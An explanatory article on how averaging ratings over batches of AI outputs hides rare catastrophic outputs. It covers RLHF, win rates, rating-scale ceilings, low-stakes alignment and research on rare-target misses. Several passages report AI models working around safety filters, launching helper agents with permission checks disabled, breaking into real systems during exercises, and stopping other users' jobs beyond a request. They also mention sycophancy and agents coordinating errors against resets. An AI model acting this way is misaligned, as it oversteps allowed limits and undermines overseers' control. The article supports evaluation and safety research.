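# How averaging over batches of outputs hides rare catastrophic behaviour from the people who rate AI models

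## What does it mean to judge a model by a batch of its outputs?

People who build AI models often need to know which of two versions is better, but nobody can read everything a model will ever write. So they collect a sample of each version's outputs, and a person or a formula compares the samples. A version that is slightly better most of the time can win the comparison even if it occasionally does something terrible.

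Suppose two models each answer the same twenty questions from the public about medicines, and a rater reads all forty answers and gives a single verdict on which model is better. The first model's answers are correct but a little stiff. Nineteen of the second model's answers are clearer and friendlier, but the twentieth tells a parent to give a toddler ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. If the rater picks the second model, nineteen small improvements have outweighed an answer that could kill a child, and people who later read the verdict can't tell from it that the model gave such an answer.

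An *output* is one response or one episode, which is a complete run of an agent on a task. A *batch* is a group of outputs from one model that someone judges together, like the twenty answers above. A *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A batch is a small sample from the policy, so sampling another twenty outputs would give a different batch.

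A *rater* is a person, or a model used in place of a person, who scores outputs or picks the better one. Model raters vary widely in how closely they match human judgments. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used four language models to compare samples from text generators, and nine people made similar comparisons as a check. Nemotron's ranking agreed fairly well with the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.67), but MiniMax-M3's had almost no relation to it.

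*Severity* is how much harm an output does, not how often such outputs occur. A *catastrophic output* is one so harmful that no number of slightly better ordinary outputs in the batch makes up for it. In *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) defined catastrophes more strictly, as events that nobody is willing to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. For Christiano, an episode is catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that people can reasonably expect it to handle. He then rates a learning method by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if no such failure happens. A rater who gives a batch a single verdict combines these two numbers into one, and nobody can recover them from the verdict.

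Judging batches is still worthwhile because some properties exist only across several outputs. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train models on comparisons between groups of outputs. One of their examples is an image generator given the prompt "a software engineer". A picture of a man is as good an answer as a picture of a woman, but a set that contains almost only men is biased, and a rater has to look at the whole set to see it.

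Averages are also the right measure when no single output matters much. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines that condition fairly exactly. Let ρ be the most that any one output can change the total value, k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on the results, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano aims for a total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, of order ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks over time. The system misbehaves for a while, developers retrain it, and the damage in between is tolerable. But this target is useful only while ρk, the harm that models can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Twenty slightly clumsy poems meet that condition, but twenty answers about children's medicines don't, because a single answer can do enough harm to make ρ enormous.

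### How judgements turn into training

Raters' verdicts rank finished models, and developers also train models on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps.

Developers first sample outputs from the model and collect judgements of them. In the formal scheme of Casper and colleagues, each judgement covers "a batch of one or more generations", so the twenty medical answers would count as a batch. In practice, a batch usually contains one output. The rater sees a prompt *x* and two responses, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and picks one.

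The next step is to fit a *reward model*, which learns from these choices to score how good a response is. Nobody observes the true score, so developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly adapted, it is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

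The left side is the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward of *y*₁ is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Developers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. A choice between two excellent answers can therefore look the same in the data as a choice between two dreadful ones.

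Finally, developers train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol E means an expected value, here the average reward over prompts drawn from the training mix *D* and responses drawn from the policy π. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, typically the model before this step, and τ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty is there because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The reward term weights each response by its probability, so a response that turns up once in a million draws contributes a millionth of its reward, however bad it is. Developers can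 change this weighting by switching to an objective such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst outcomes.

### Three places where averaging happens

In the medical example, the rater does the averaging mentally, by reading the outputs, forming an impression and reporting it. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) describes a similar real test, in which users looked over 46 pictures of golden retrievers from each of two image generators and had to decide which did better. They clicked on individual pictures and complained about the shape of noses and the number of legs. Four of them then named the same model, and one gave no definite answer. Each user had to decide privately how to weigh flaws such as extra legs against strengths such as a well-drawn coat. Laboratories also judge language models by impression. OpenAI's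 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which in-house experts spend time with a new model before release to get a feel for how it behaves.

Many evaluations avoid the overall impression and pool a large number of single judgements instead. The annotator instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) ask for 450 separate verdicts on pairs of responses, and the researchers randomise the labels A and B afresh on every row, so that a rater cannot follow one model through the spreadsheet. Any view of the model has to come from counting. The company Cohere, in its report on its language model, *Command A* (2025), counts like this:

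$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Cohere's raters could call a response "much better" or "slightly better", but either answer counts as one win. A full evaluation covers 800 samples, so a response that turns a win into a loss lowers the win rate by an eighth of a percentage point, whether it is lethal or just badly organised. Cohere found that using the whole five-point scale left the ranking of models unchanged. That offers some reassurance about ordinary quality but not much about catastrophic outputs, because raters can't give a stronger verdict than "much better", even when the losing answer is lethal.

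Pooling judgements can also hide something that raters notice only a minority of the time. Casper and colleagues imagine a rater who always values type A actions at 1, but values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, having overlooked their merit. B has the higher average value, 4 against 1, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Likewise, an output that raters recognise as dangerous in 40% of comparisons still wins most of them if raters find it slightly better written in the other 60%.

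Averaging over prompts is a separate issue, since it would happen even if every judgement were perfect. A model may be safe on nearly everything and dangerous on one kind of question, and a score averaged over prompts weights that kind of question by its share of the prompt set. Google's tests of its image generator *Imagen 3* (2024) use 2,500 ratings to compare two models on a given prompt set, spread evenly over the prompts. One set has 1,600 prompts, so a typical prompt in it gets one or two ratings. The researchers treat each rating as a match between two models and convert the results into Elo scores, the single-number ratings used in chess. The RLHF objective takes the same kind of average over the mix of training prompts.

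An earlier Google test, of the first Imagen, used all three kinds of averaging. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), raters saw two sets of eight images, one from each model, and could answer only that they preferred A, preferred B or were indifferent. The researchers pooled all the raters' answers and reported percentages for a collection of 200 prompts in 11 categories. One appalling image is therefore averaged with the rest of its set, then across raters and then across prompts. An appendix gives results by category, which partly undoes the last average but not the first two.

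### Missing from the batch, or present and outweighed

If the second model in the medical example instead gave a lethal dose in one answer out of a thousand, the chance that a batch of twenty contained such an answer would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. In the other 98% of batches, a rater who preferred the second model would have misjudged none of the answers they saw, because none of them contained a lethal dose. The rater in the original example did see the dangerous answer and gave it too little weight.

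The two failures are easy to confuse because they lead to the same verdict, but they need different fixes. Collecting more outputs helps with absence but not with weight. A batch of 20,000 would contain about twenty lethal answers, but these would still be one in a thousand, so their expected effect on the batch average would be no larger than before.

Psychologists have found the same two problems in how people learn about risks from experience. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate the sampling problem with a doctor who gives the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If 2 children in 10,000 have a seizure afterwards, the doctor must give 3,466 shots for an even chance of seeing one case, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. They also report that even after ample experience, people can act as if rare events were rarer than they are,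 for instance because a few recent cases sway them more than the long record. A review of the field, *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, supports treating the two problems as separate. People in these experiments tend to look at only five to ten samples per option, few enough to miss many rare events. But their choices still differ from those of people who read the odds in advance, even after researchers exclude sampling error.

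An experiment by Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, comes close to isolating the weighting problem. Participants repeatedly chose between pictures of doors. For one group, one door always took away 4 points, while another took away nothing nine times out of ten and 40 points otherwise, so the average loss was the same. After each choice, participants saw the outcomes of both doors, so they could see the large loss when it occurred, whichever door they had chosen. In the second half of the experiment, they still chose the risky door 79% of the time.

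Mason and colleagues reproduce the broad pattern with a simple model in which a person recalls three past outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average. A loss that occurs one time in ten is missing from the three recalled outcomes 73% of the time (0.9³). If people do something like this, the same sampling failure can happen again when they recall evidence they have already seen in full.

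It is uncertain how far this applies to a rater with a lethal answer on the page. Losing 40 points is minor, and the size of the loss did make some difference. When the rare bad outcome was only a missed gain, participants took the risk 91% of the time. Hertwig and Wulff also describe a "hot-stove effect", in which one very bad experience puts people off an option for good. A rater who takes in the painkiller answer might react that way and reject the second model outright.

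A fault that isn't rare can also be given too little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because test scores were generally good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

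## When does an average rank a dangerous model above a safe one?

Suppose raters score outputs from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Model A averages 5.0 and never does anything terrible. Model B averages 5.2 on ordinary outputs, but one output in 10,000 is catastrophic, like the painkiller answer, and the rater gives it a 1. These are ideal raters, who read everything, miss nothing and use the scale as instructed. B still wins, because its mean score is

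$$0.9999 \times 5.2 + 0.0001 \times 1 \approx 5.1996$$

The catastrophic outputs lower B's mean by 0.0004. Its lead on ordinary outputs is 0.2, nearly 500 times as large.

The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but developers report rates in this range for less serious misbehaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had detected Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, more rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

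The whole example comes down to one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that an output from B is catastrophic, *L* the number of points that such an output loses compared with an ordinary one, and *d* B's lead over A on ordinary outputs. B ranks above A whenever

$$pL < d$$

Here *pL* is 0.0001 × 4.2, or 0.00042, and *d* is 0.2. An evaluation can wrongly favour B by underestimating *p* or *L*. Small samples usually give an estimate of zero for *p*, rating scales cap *L*, and pairwise comparisons leave out *L*.

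### Small samples usually miss the failure

Each output from B is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that a batch contains at least one catastrophe is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A batch of 20 outputs has a 0.2% chance of including a catastrophe. In the other 99.8% of batches, raters see a model that looks better than A. An evaluation of 800 outputs, the size Cohere uses, has a 7.7% chance of including a catastrophe. Testers would need about 6,900 outputs for an even chance of seeing one and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A sample with no catastrophes puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but with 20 outputs that limit is very loose.

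Users see far more of a model's answers than testers do. If B answers a million questions a day, about 100 of its answers will be catastrophic, and if it answers a billion, about 100,000 will be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes this point about models that answer billions of queries a day, where even very rare behaviour is bound to occur.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a drawback of testing on ordinary prompts. Such a test keeps every behaviour at its real frequency, so it yields too few examples of the rare ones to measure them. The paper examines severe overuse of computing resources, which is costly but seldom appears under ordinary prompts. A method built to find this behaviour provoked it across twelve models.

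The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers to a single prompt. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. Users usually get answers with some randomness. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who asks eight times has a 34% chance of seeing at least one, but a greedy test records no risk if its one answer is harmless. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compared greedy answers with eight random samples per prompt across a range of models. Greedy testing tended to hide a larger share of the risk in more capable models.

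All of this assumes that test outputs come from the same mix of situations as real use, which matters because *p* can vary enormously between situations. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incident as serious, so the rate over this larger collection is about one in 120 million. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the worst incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing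 to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

These figures cover different sets of models, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tester could honestly report a failure rate of 80% or of almost zero, depending on which situations the average covers. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. Drawing more outputs from its existing tests would not have covered that situation.

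### Rating scales put a ceiling on the harm

Suppose testers collect enough outputs, say ten million from each model, to measure B's failure rate almost exactly. B still ranks above A, with a mean of 5.1996. It would fall behind only if the rater scored each lethal answer below about −1,995, which is 0.2 / 0.0001 = 2,000 points below B's usual score. On a 1 to 7 scale, a lethal answer can score at most 4.2 points below it.

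A model would lose about 2,000 points if 333 of its answers dropped from a perfect 7 to a useless 1. B should therefore lose if one lethal answer is worse than 333 useless ones, and most people would say it is far worse. But the scale gives a lethal answer the same score as a useless one.

Because of the ceiling, B could also fail much more often and still win. With a loss of 4.2 points per catastrophe, B stays ahead until about one output in 21 is catastrophic. It would still win if one answer in 25 were lethal, but at one in 20, as in the medical example, it would lose by a hundredth of a point.

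A 100-point scale wouldn't solve this, because 2,000 would still be off the scale. Treating ratings as quantities is also a problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that an output rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated 5. Averages make sense only if an improvement of five points is worth exactly five improvements of one point. Nobody tells raters to use the scale that way, and they would find it hard to do so with only seven numbers.

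Bad behaviour can become rarer but more severe. In April 2026 Anthropic published its test report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group of outside users. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but judged that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger by leading them up harder climbs.

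In the terms of the example, *p* fell while *L* rose. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. But when a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs that other users were running. Anthropic says all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A score that counted unwanted actions would have ranked the new model as safer than Opus 4.6.

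The parallel with model B isn't exact, because part of the extra risk came from people, who gave a more capable model harder jobs, more access and less supervision. *L* therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on its outputs, and a rater who sees only the outputs can't know it. The worst behaviours were also easy to miss by sampling. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use it as an agent, and the test didn't find them. One reason Anthropic gives is that they are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts.

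### Comparisons leave out the size of the harm

Many evaluations ask raters only which of two outputs is better. Suppose B's ordinary outputs beat A's 55% of the time, and its catastrophic outputs always lose. B's win rate is then 0.9999 × 55%, or 54.99%. It drops below half only if more than one in eleven of B's outputs are catastrophic. Each catastrophe lowers B's total by at most one win, whatever the size of *L*, so the result would be the same if each one killed a thousand people.

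Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other model has better spelling and style on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements add up to only 0.4.

They also prove that no method of analysing comparisons can reliably avoid this. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about poems, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that sees only those data must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons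 doesn't help, because the two datasets would still be identical.

How often raters disagree is only a limited guide to how much better one answer is than another. If 99 raters out of 100 prefer one answer, the difference is probably larger than if 60 do, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses this to turn choices into rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, agree that this would work if a single rater judged the same pairs many times and chose as the formula predicts. But Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so both improvements get the same large reward. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any given pair, so we can't see how often raters would disagree about it.

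The Bradley–Terry formula supports Whitfill and Slocum's position on catastrophes. If two answers are ten reward points apart, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they are 2,000 points apart, it never wins in any dataset that people could collect. Most datasets are no use for distinguishing these two gaps, so raters' inconsistency can be used to estimate the size of a difference only when the difference is small enough for raters to disagree about it.

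Disagreement between raters causes further losses. Gölz and colleagues model users with different tastes, where each user's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and a number β measures how reliably users pick the option they like better. If each user makes one comparison, every method has cases where the best available option would give users at least about β/2 times as much satisfaction on average as the one the method picks, or about five times as much when β is 10. They also show that RLHF without its KL penalty picks the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons, a voting rule called the Borda count. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two models, effectively use the same rule. In this setting, a reward model's scores rank options exactly as win rates do, even though they look like measurements of quality.

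Whitfill and Slocum tested how often this matters, using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. Training on comparisons alone favoured the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases. When raters also put a price on each improvement, training favoured the preferred model in 90%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and comparisons alone were right in only a third of them. So counting wins usually favours the preferred model, and its errors are concentrated in cases where one difference matters much more than the others.

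The differences in their wider dataset are mostly ordinary. In their example of a strongly preferred answer, the question is about data structures and the losing response is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. A comparison involving a lethal answer would be far more lopsided, so 83% is probably a generous guide to how comparisons would handle model B.

### What averages get right

None of this makes averaging itself the culprit. If raters could give a catastrophe its true cost, B's mean would put it in the right place:

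| Points that a catastrophe costs | B's mean | Model ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (a score of 1) | 5.1996 | B |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | B |
| 2,000 | 5.00 | tie |
| 20,000 | 3.20 | A |
| 1,000,000 | −94.80 | A |

Any penalty above 2,000 points for a catastrophic output puts A first, so people can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the exact penalty. One person could set it at 20,000 points and another at a million, and both would rank A first.

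Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a developer's preferences between models meet four conditions, rewards can be chosen so that the preferred model always has the higher average. They also show that, with enough data on how much each improvement is worth, training for the highest average reward produces the model the developer likes best. Two of the conditions are mild, requiring only that the developer can compare any two models and that the preferences are not circular. The other two, continuity and independence, are more debatable.

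Continuity means that if one outcome is excellent, another mediocre and a third terrible, some sufficiently small risk of the terrible outcome is worth taking to get the excellent one instead of the mediocre one. Someone who thinks no number of friendlier answers could make up for a child's death rejects this. For that person, no finite penalty for a catastrophe is large enough, and no average can represent their view. But their position is hard to use for ranking models, because in principle a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, including the lethal answer. If the penalty were infinite, A and B would both have an average of minus infinity, and the much safer model would rank no higher. A very high but finite penalty avoids this and still puts A well ahead.

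Independence requires a mixture of answers to be worth the average of their separate values. It fails for the image generator asked for a software engineer, because the mix of images itself has value. But this exception doesn't strengthen the case for B, because a lethal answer is just as lethal when it is mixed with other answers.

Averaging also has the practical advantage of cancelling noise. Suppose raters' scores scatter around the true quality by about one point. A 0.2-point difference between two models can't be detected from one score each, but with 200 outputs from each, the difference is twice the standard error. Judging each model by its worst score would be much more sensitive to rating mistakes. If raters enter a 1 by mistake once in 1,000 outputs, B would have about ten false catastrophes for every real one, and A would have some false ones too. Those mistakes would lower each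 model's average by only about 0.004 points, which would barely affect the ranking.

Averaging cancels only random errors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for making an AI research agent safe, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors by human judges to cancel out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. If every rater overlooks the same wrong dose, averaging over more raters gives a more precise score that is still wrong.

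Setting the right penalty for a catastrophe doesn't solve the sampling problem either. If the penalty is a million points, B's true mean is −94.80. But 99.8% of batches of 20 contain no catastrophe and still average about 5.2, while nearly all the rest average about −50,000. No batch average comes near the true mean. Testers who correct the scale but still use small batches will almost always keep choosing B.

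### When average performance is enough

Testers don't need to weight outputs by severity or collect enormous samples when a system meets Christiano's low-stakes condition, which requires that no small number of outputs matters much. The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

Christiano argues that average performance is then enough, starting from a single decision at time *t*. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs *y* now and behaves well from then on. Christiano defines ρ as the largest difference in this value between two possible outputs. Because *U*ₜ includes all later consequences, an irreversible harm makes ρ large even if nobody notices it at the time.

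The system's total loss, measured against a system that behaves well throughout, is the sum of its losses from each decision. If developers can score decisions correctly, they can keep training the system on the situations it encounters. For training problems with a convex loss, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, the total loss then stays within Christiano's target. Neural networks don't have a convex loss, but Christiano argues informally that whatever prevents training from finding the best possible network also holds back the well-behaved network in the comparison.

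When the condition holds, the flaws in the two-model example matter little. A failure missing from the test sample turns up in use, where it does little harm and becomes training data. A seven-point scale is also adequate if no output is really more than six points worse than another. Using a form with a fixed lowest score therefore amounts to assuming that the stakes are low.

Model B doesn't meet the condition. If it answers a million questions a day and its developer retrains it once a week, about 700 people get catastrophic answers before the first correction, which comes too late for anyone who has died from following them.

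Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer might try to meet the condition. Their hypothetical agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, then the developer resets the data centre. The agent makes errors in at most a small fraction ε of its actions, and the developer argues that serious sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions.

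Suppose the average error rate ε is 0.1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run. If sabotage needs ten bad actions, the chance of that many in one run is about one in nine million. If it needs only one, the chance is 63%, even though the average error rate is the same.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. An agent that wanted to cause harm could coordinate its errors, and Buhl and colleagues list coordination between runs and interference with the resets as ways their argument could fail. They also say the argument doesn't work where a few bad actions can cause unacceptable harm. Developers can't rely on retraining in those cases, because the damage may be done before they can respond, so they need some advance assurance that the system won't behave differently once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems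 will probably not meet the low-stakes condition.

Developers can sometimes get closer to it by restricting where people use a model. Anthropic urged outside users of Claude Mythos Preview not to deploy it in settings where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Following that advice keeps ρ down without changing the model.

Commenters on Christiano's essay argued mainly about what the condition leaves out. One liked that it is an assumption about the world rather than the AI system, which makes it harder to assume the problem away. Another wondered whether it might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano had acknowledged a similar loophole, since the stakes can depend on how developers train the system. He thought a method that creates its own high stakes must also deal with them.

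A later commenter thought existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes version, partly because the scenarios that now worry people depend more on abrupt, irreversible events. That may be too optimistic. Christiano's essay describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change happens slowly, but things still get worse through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. No single output there does much harm, but people misjudge the outputs in the same direction, so averaging their judgements can't remove the error.

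Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that, in high-stakes settings, people make fewer mistakes about severe harms than about mild ones, so that the remaining errors are inconsequential. That would help if raters were overlooking the lethal answer, but Model B's raters notice it every time it appears and can score it no lower than 1.

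## Do people notice one terrible output among many ordinary ones?

Model B's raters were idealised. A real rater has to spot the lethal dose, possibly after hours of harmless answers, and then let it outweigh everything they liked about the other answers. Psychologists have mainly used pictures to study the first step and gambles to study the second, so much of the evidence about raters is indirect.

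### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In a visual search experiment, people look at a long series of pictures and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. When it appeared in 1% of pictures instead of 50%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

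A lethal answer that a rater misses gets the same score as the harmless answers around it. If raters missed 30% of model B's lethal answers, the penalty needed to bring B level with A would rise from 2,000 points to about 2,860.

One explanation is that people raise their threshold for saying "present". Many pictures are ambiguous, and the right amount of evidence to demand depends on how common targets are. Let *p* be the prevalence. By standard decision theory, someone who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should say "present" only if the evidence is more than

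$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

times as likely to come from a picture with a target as from one without. If both errors cost the same, this number is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. For one lethal answer in 10,000 it is 9,999. So a rater who shrugs off a slightly odd dose isn't necessarily being careless, since most odd-looking doses will turn out to be fine. The mistake is to treat a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the rater should flag any dose that looks even slightly more like a lethal one than a harmless one.

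People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* shows that how long they search depends on how quickly they found earlier targets. The researchers tracked people's eyes and controlled when targets appeared in the displays. When targets appeared early, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds (about 25%) sooner than in a control experiment, after looking at fewer items. A rater who usually finds an answer's worst flaw in the first paragraph might likewise stop reading closely before reaching a dangerous dose in the sixth.

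In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students search displays, 10% of which contained a target. Students who found more of these rare targets also tended to spend longer on a display before deciding that it had no target. In an earlier study they describe, 3 of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. A small panel of raters could therefore be much better or worse than average at noticing a rare terrible output.

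A newer explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls. After one in four displays, they said whether they had been thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more often when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little once the model included mind wandering. But the best models were often only slightly better than the alternatives, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too. They also suspect that they underestimated the role of mind wandering, because the questions kept bringing people's attention back to the task.

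These explanations predict different mistakes. A rater with a raised threshold sees the dose, finds it a bit high and moves on. A rater who stops early never reaches it. A rater whose mind has wandered may look at the words without taking them in. Airport screeners, who often take only about six seconds per image, can make a similar mistake. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that looking directly at a threat doesn't guarantee recognising it.

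### Feedback can make the problem worse

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target, from their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else. When targets were rare, thresholds were higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, but sensitivity did not reliably change.

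The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "absent" was the correct answer, so people learn to expect no target. Summaries after each block of pictures had no such effect, although all the evidence on these came from a single publication.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which can happen when journals are less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

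Raters of AI outputs seldom find out right away that they have missed something, so studies without feedback are a better guide to their behaviour. In some of these studies, people sort items into categories one at a time, and when one category becomes rarer, they start to count more borderline items as members of it. This shift, called prevalence-induced concept change, is in the opposite direction to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In visual search, withholding feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

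If concept change applies to raters, someone who hasn't seen a dangerous answer for an hour will start to call careless answers dangerous. This rater would miss fewer lethal answers, but would also give more of the careless ones a 1 on a seven-point scale, so a lethal answer would stand out even less.

### Experts miss rare targets too

Breast cancer screening provides the most realistic test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found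 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think they are looking at real patients. The radiologists also didn't get immediate feedback about misses, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on that feedback.

A higher threshold may not fully explain these results. It should reduce false alarms as it increases misses, but false alarms fell only from 27% to 20%, which could be chance. By the usual formula, the miss and false-alarm rates imply that sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cases of each kind, that drop may be noise, but early stopping and lapses of attention could also have contributed. Evans and colleagues also mention a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence made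 no difference to radiologists' overall accuracy. A later analysis of Gur's data found that the radiologists' confidence did change, which fits a shift in threshold.

Newly trained airport security officers also missed rare threats in simulated screening, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the low-prevalence effect. Hiring doctors to rate medical answers would still help, because they know what a safe dose is, but they wouldn't be immune to the effect.

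One medical study is more encouraging. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, showed lung scans to ten radiologists and ten novices, who searched for three kinds of abnormality at once:

| Abnormality | Share of scans | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla (an air pocket, usually unimportant) | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
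| Ground-glass nodule (sometimes an early cancer) | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, unimportant abnormality most often. Among novices, the differences between the three rates could be due to chance. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the radiologists did well on the rare lesions because they knew which ones were serious.

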